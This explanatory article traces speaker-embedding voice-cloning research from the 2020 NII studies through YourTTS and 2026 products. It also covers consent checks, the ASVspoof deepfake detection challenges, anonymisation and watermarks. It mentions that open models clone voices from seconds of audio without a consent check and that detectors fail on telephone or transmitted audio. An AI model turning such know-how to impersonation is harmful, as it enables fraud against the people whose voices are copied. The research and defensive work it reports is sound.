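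Neither substitute made the copies sound more like the test speakers. Similarity stayed at 2.7 with the speed-altered voices, and every model with the extra collections scored between 2.4 and 2.6. Among models that took letters as input, the baseline scored 2.8, and every addition lowered the score.

The extra collections made seen speakers sound more natural, which the team had not expected. With channel labels and a suitable dialect embedding, naturalness scores for these speakers rose from 3.6 to 3.9 with phonemes and from 3.7 to 4.0 with letters. Only some dialect embeddings worked, and others ruined the speech.

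Accents also improved for unseen speakers in the phoneme models. Adding the collections cut the accent distance for test speakers from 1.12 to 0.93, and the best dialect embedding cut it to 0.79. Vocoded speech scored 0.32, so the synthetic speech still lacked much of each accent. In the letter models, four of the five dialect embeddings increased the distance for test speakers.

Cooper and colleagues also counted a rise in similarity on the development speakers, from 2.0 to 2.4, as an improvement. The model that reached 2.4 used dialect embedding 4 and scored 1.1 for naturalness, so nearly everyone gave it the lowest possible rating. Its similarity scores for seen and unseen speakers also moved closer together, as they would if listeners could no longer tell who was speaking and chose ratings near the middle. Its accent distance was also better than the baseline's, so that measure is doubtful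 for badly broken speech too.

### A different starting point

In November 2020 the team examined the recordings that a model trains on before VCTK. The original system started with the single-voice Nancy recordings. In *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations*, Cooper, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared this with four alternatives. One model trained on VCTK alone. Another started with LJSpeech, a public-domain set of audiobook readings by one person. The other two started with LJSpeech, then trained on a large set of home-recorded audiobooks, and finished on VCTK.

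The audiobooks came from LibriTTS, whose makers had sorted the readers by how accurately speech-recognition software transcribed them. The cleaner part that the team used has 854 speakers, and the harder part has 1,148. The team measured likeness by comparing x-vectors of the synthetic speech with those of the target's real speech. Because the TTS models used LDE embeddings, this was a more independent check than the x-vector comparison in the original study.

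| Recordings used before VCTK | Cosine similarity: seen | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Nancy (the original recipe) | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| LJSpeech | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| LJSpeech, then 854 audiobook readers | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LJSpeech, then 1,148 audiobook readers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Starting from the 854 cleaner readers gave the highest similarity for both groups of unseen speakers, but closed only part of the gap with seen speakers. The larger collection did worse than the smaller one, and listeners also rated its copies least similar to their targets. Cooper and colleagues concluded that poor recordings had cancelled the benefit of extra speakers. Noise may not fully explain the result, because the two parts had similar estimated signal-to-noise ratios (39.5 and 38.0). Strong accents or unclear reading also make speech hard to transcribe.

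Listeners heard no significant difference in similarity between models that started from Nancy and those that started from LJSpeech. On the test speakers, they found the LJSpeech version more natural. Anyone could now get equally good results from public recordings, without the Nancy model, which the team had been unable to share. Cooper and colleagues also said that home recordings had proved useful, which they presented as good news for languages with few studio recordings.

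The team also found that WaveRNN, a faster vocoder, sounded about as good as WaveNet. Raising the audio's sampling rate from 16 to 24 kHz made the speech more natural, but significantly improved similarity only for seen speakers. Long sentences remained a serious weakness. When the team tried ten very long ones, 55 to 85 percent of the attempts, depending on the model, broke off early, ran on or had gaps.

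### When a computer's score does match listeners

The November study also found a correlation of 0.89 between cosine similarity and listeners' similarity ratings. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies measured different things. EER measures how well an embedding network tells real people apart before any cloning happens, while cosine similarity, as used here, is measured on the finished clone. If a TTS model receives an excellent embedding but fails to reproduce the voice, the clone's cosine similarity drops while the network's EER stays the same.

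A correlation of 0.89 also doesn't mean that cosine similarity can pick the best of several similar models. The comparison covered seen and unseen speakers together, and both listeners and the computer score seen speakers much higher. That difference is enough to produce a strong correlation. Chen and colleagues found a related problem with their pairs of real recordings. Simply scoring each pair 1 for the same person and 0 for different people gave a correlation of 0.715 with listeners' ratings. Among the November models, the one that listeners rated most similar to the test speakers had started from LJSpeech and used WaveRNN. Its lead over the models trained on the 854 readers was not statistically significant, but its cosine similarity was 0.52, tied for the lowest in the table.

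## Voice cloning and the group's warnings from 2021 to 2026

The gap between copies and real recordings closed first on VCTK. *YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) described a TTS system that copied eleven unseen VCTK speakers from a single sentence each. On a scale from 1 to 5, native English speakers gave its best-known English-only version 4.16 for similarity, and real recordings of the same people 4.19. In the 2020 study's second listening test, the best system, which averaged 50 clips per speaker, had scored 1.8 points below real recordings.

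### What YourTTS changed

A larger set of voices can't explain that result. The English-only version started from the single-voice LJSpeech recordings, then learned from VCTK's other 98 speakers, about as many as the 2020 system had. The design was different, though. The 2020 team had trained its vocoder separately, while Casanova and colleagues trained the vocoder and acoustic model together, with no mel spectrogram in between. Casanova's team also fed the speaker embedding into more of the system, including the vocoder and the part that sets how long each sound lasts. They did not test these changes one at a time, so their results don't show which mattered most.

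The embedding still came from a speaker verification network. The team chose H/ASP, a public network trained on VoxCeleb2, because it had the best results on a standard VoxCeleb test.

The team also tried an extra training target, the speaker consistency loss. It rewards the model for producing speech whose embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of the real recording:

L = −(α/n) Σ_i cos_sim(φ(g_i), φ(h_i))

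g_i is a real recording, h_i is the model's version of it, φ computes the embedding, and n is the number of recordings in the batch. The constant α, which the team set to 9, controls how much this target counts. Listeners noticed no clear benefit from the extra target: the English-only version scored 4.13 with it and 4.16 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

The results on other collections were worse. The table gives listeners' similarity scores for unseen speakers from VCTK, the LibriTTS audiobooks and a set of Portuguese audiobooks.

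| Speech | VCTK | LibriTTS | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.19 | 4.22 | 4.41 |
| Trained on VCTK | 4.16 | 3.98 | – |
| … plus Portuguese and French | 4.10 | 4.01 | 3.19 |
| … plus 1,151 audiobook readers, with the consistency loss | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.07 |

In Portuguese, the copies scored more than a point below real recordings. The model was trained on only one Portuguese speaker, a man, and the last version in the table copied women (2.84) less closely than men (3.29). So the gap between seen and unseen speakers remained for voices unlike those in the training data. Casanova and colleagues called this gap an open research question, and they recommended fine-tuning on less than a minute of speech for unusual voices or recording conditions.

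Their automatic measure may be unreliable. By cosine similarity, the English-only copies of VCTK speakers were closer to their targets (0.864) than other real recordings of the same people were (0.824). The team suggested that audible breathing in VCTK had interfered with the encoder. As in the 2020 study, listeners never rated pairs of different people.

### Continuing from a recorded clip

A speaker embedding can hold only limited detail, which Jia and colleagues thought was why longer clips had stopped helping. A newer kind of system avoids this limit by working directly from the clip.

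Xin Wang, a co-author of the 2020 study, outlined the method in a lecture at the Muroran Institute of Technology in June 2026. According to the slides, *Progress of Speech Generative AI and Countermeasures against Speech Deepfake* (Wang, 2026), the first component is a neural codec, with an encoder that turns sound into a sequence of numbered codes and a decoder that turns codes back into sound. A language model, like those that predict the next word in a text, then learns to predict the next code from the words to be spoken and the codes so far. To clone a voice, the user supplies the new text and the codes of a reference clip, and the model continues the sequence. Voices rarely change halfway through a recording, so a model that has learned to continue recordings well tends to keep the same voice.

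In principle this preserves more than an embedding can, because the model can use the whole clip, including its rhythm and intonation, which Google's 2018 clones had largely lost. The model can also copy things the user may not want, such as echo.

Zyphra's *Zonos-v0.1*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, supports both methods. It accepts either a speaker embedding or an audio prefix, an opening clip that the model continues. Its successor, *ZONOS2*, generates codec codes from text and a speaker embedding. That embedding comes from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verification network related to the one that produces x-vectors.

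Training data also grew. Zyphra trained Zonos-v0.1 on more than 200,000 hours of speech, over 4,500 times the 44 hours in VCTK. That increase alone could account for much of the progress since 2020, regardless of how the speaker is described to the model.

### Three encoders in one system

If developers still take embeddings from speaker verification, the choice of embedding matters. Kunešová and colleagues returned to this question in 2025 by training YourTTS three times on the same Czech recordings of 1,062 people, once each with the original H/ASP encoder, an x-vector encoder and ECAPA-TDNN. All three encoders came from speaker recognition, so the study could not show whether an encoder trained jointly with the TTS model would do better.

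The team cloned the voices of 24 people from Czech radio, including well-known politicians and actors, using 30 seconds of clean speech from each. Every clone spoke the same sentence. Twenty-three listeners compared the clones with real clips and rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an even chance that both voices belonged to the same person.

H/ASP averaged 47.3, ECAPA-TDNN 42.6 and x-vectors 41.0. All three differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

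H/ASP may have led because of how it was trained. Its training combined ordinary classification with a target based on comparing recordings, while ECAPA-TDNN is normally trained to classify speakers with a margin between them. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that networks trained by comparison match listeners' judgements better. But the encoders also differed in how they processed the reference, with the H/ASP version averaging embeddings from ten short segments and the other two using the whole recording. ECAPA-TDNN's embedding was also smaller, with 192 numbers against 512 for the others.

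The listening test included no real recordings for comparison, but the team's automatic test did. The table shows the average cosine distance from real recordings of the target, measured with ECAPA-TDNN. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a lower value means the voices are more alike.

| Speech compared with the target's real recordings | Distance |
|---|---|
| Another real clip of the target | 0.277 |
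| Clone using H/ASP | 0.524 |
| Clone using ECAPA-TDNN | 0.533 |
| Real clip of the most similar other speaker | 0.593 |
| Clone using x-vectors | 0.696 |
| Real clip of an average other speaker | 0.814 |

The best clones were a little over halfway from an average stranger's voice to the real person's, and only slightly closer to the target than the most similar of the other 23 speakers. This was one of the more favorable measurements. With another of the four networks the team used to measure similarity, all three sets of clones were further from their targets than an average stranger was. The clones may have picked up the sound of the home recordings used for training, while all the real clips came from radio.

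The design's near-perfect scores on VCTK in 2021 therefore did not show that it could copy every speaker's voice. The Czech study tested a 2021 design, and current commercial systems may do much better.

### Cloning in late 2026

Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* is a small open-weight model with 0.9 billion parameters, support for 43 languages and a licence that permits commercial use. Its sample code loads a reference clip of 5 to 10 seconds, computes a speaker embedding and generates a sentence in that voice, without checking that the speaker has agreed. The 2020 system used the same steps, but they now take about ten lines of code and a far shorter sample.

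Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, released on 23 September 2026, requires consent to clone a voice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that it needs 30 seconds of audio. The user must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving permission, and the system checks that the two voices match before it creates the copy. This check is a speaker-verification task, so the technology that gave cloning systems their embeddings now also helps to restrict cloning.

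Google also blocks voice cloning in its AI Studio tool in places including the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026).

Thirty seconds is a product requirement and probably not a technical minimum, since open models accept less. It is harder to establish how close the copies are. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* promises "accurate voice copies" from seconds of audio, but the benchmarks published there cover expressiveness, accents, style control and listeners' general preferences, not how much a clone resembles the person it copies.

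### What the group said in public

Yamagishi and his colleagues were discussing misuse before they posted the 2020 paper. In September 2019, a month earlier, their institute published an interview with Yamagishi, Wang and Fuming Fang, who all co-wrote the paper, and Isao Echizen, a specialist in fake images. In NII Today's *Tackling Fakes* (2019), Yamagishi said that computer speech had become impossible to tell from a human voice, and asked readers to imagine the risks if someone malicious could synthesise their voices without permission.

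He thought the research should continue because speech synthesis could entertain people and restore the voices of those who had lost them through illness. The group would therefore develop the technology alongside protections against misuse. Echizen went further, saying researchers had a duty to anticipate methods of attack and publicise the threats.

The group's main research project, "VoicePersonae: Speaker identity cloning and protection", had the same double purpose. It ran from 2018 to 2023, according to *Automatic evaluation of the authenticity of "avatars" of celebrities*, a page from JST, the Japanese agency that funded it.

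After the 2019 detection challenge described below, Nextrends Asia's *Deepfakes synthetic media in the age of deep learning* explained the institute's work to general readers. According to the article, cloning a voice required "as little as a few minutes" of speech, recorded in a very quiet place and transcribed. The institute's researchers still saw making a high-quality voice from a very short, untranscribed and perhaps noisy clip as a challenge.

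In a keynote, Yamagishi (2021) described companies' plans for "digital clones" that would combine a person's voice and face with dialogue reflecting their habits, preferences and thoughts.

By 2026 the stated amount of speech needed to clone a voice had fallen from minutes to seconds. In his June lecture, Wang showed a ten-second reference clip and pointed to the many cloning models available online. The audience was listening to a clone of his voice, which he said could read tongue-twisters better than he could, as his slides read, "Of course, my own voice can be easily cloned."

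The following month, JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) attributed to the institute the claim that a convincing voice clone needs only a few seconds of audio, but cited no experiment to support it. The article's main example of fraud was a scam in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in early 2024. That scam involved a video call with several fake colleagues, so it is not evidence about voice cloning alone.

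### Can people and machines tell?

Wang said in his lecture that people do not judge fake speech reliably, and that their judgement varies with the listener and the system that made the fake. In the largest test he showed, 1,145 people judged speech from 2019, so it is weak evidence about clones from 2026, though newer fakes are unlikely to be easier to detect. There is some more recent evidence from the Czech listeners, whose median rating for clones made with H/ASP was exactly 50, meaning they thought the voice was as likely as not to be the real person's.

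Since 2015, researchers from the institute and elsewhere have run the ASVspoof challenge about every two years. The organisers distribute real and fake speech, and teams compete to build software that tells the two apart. For the 2019 edition, companies and laboratories made the fakes from recordings that Yamagishi had published earlier. One of their systems used Tacotron 2, the TTS model in Google's 2018 cloning system.

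Forty-nine teams submitted results in 2019, and the best, from an American security company, had an error rate of 0.2 percent. The five best detectors caught about 99 percent of some of the most natural-sounding fakes. Detectors built with the winning methods from 2015 made 15 times as many errors. But Wang had warned in the 2019 interview that such accuracy depended on combining several detectors, and that a single one did substantially worse.

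The larger problem is that detectors do worse on unfamiliar material. Wang reported that one detector trained on the 2019 data had an average equal error rate (EER) of 3.11 percent on that year's test. On the two 2021 tests, which added compressed or transmitted audio and more kinds of fake, its EER was 22.79 and 24.88 percent. The fifth edition moved to crowdsourced speech and added attacks designed to mislead detectors, which is closer to what a detector would face outside the laboratory.

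In a technical report on detecting deepfake speech under poor conditions, a separate Japanese team (Tsutsumi, Goto and colleagues, 2026) used eleven recent zero-shot models to clone Japanese speakers recorded by telephone, over the messaging service Telegram and in face-to-face interviews. The clones raised a verification system's equal error rate (EER) from 0.91 percent to as much as 11.63 percent. Existing deepfake detectors had an EER of up to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

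The lower EER for speaker verification is calculated at a threshold chosen with the clones in mind, so a system tuned only against human impostors could accept many more of them. After the team adapted the detectors to recordings made under the same poor conditions, their EER fell to 2 percent or less for known cloning models and also improved for unknown ones. The 50 percent figure therefore applies to detectors without this adaptation and is not a permanent limit.

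Yamagishi's group has also used speaker embeddings to protect people's privacy. In one anonymisation method that Wang described, software computes the x-vector of a recording and searches a pool of other speakers for those least like the original speaker. It averages the embeddings of a random selection of them and resynthesises the speech in the resulting voice. The words stay the same, and ideally a verification system can do no better than guess who spoke. Accent, choice of words and the length of individual sounds can still reveal the speaker's identity.

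Watermarks are another option when the maker of a TTS system cooperates. Google adds an inaudible one to every clip from its Gemini audio models. In a 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, watermark detectors made almost no errors on untouched audio, but their EER rose above 50 percent under some transmission conditions. Wang still considered watermarks useful if researchers could make them more robust and secure.
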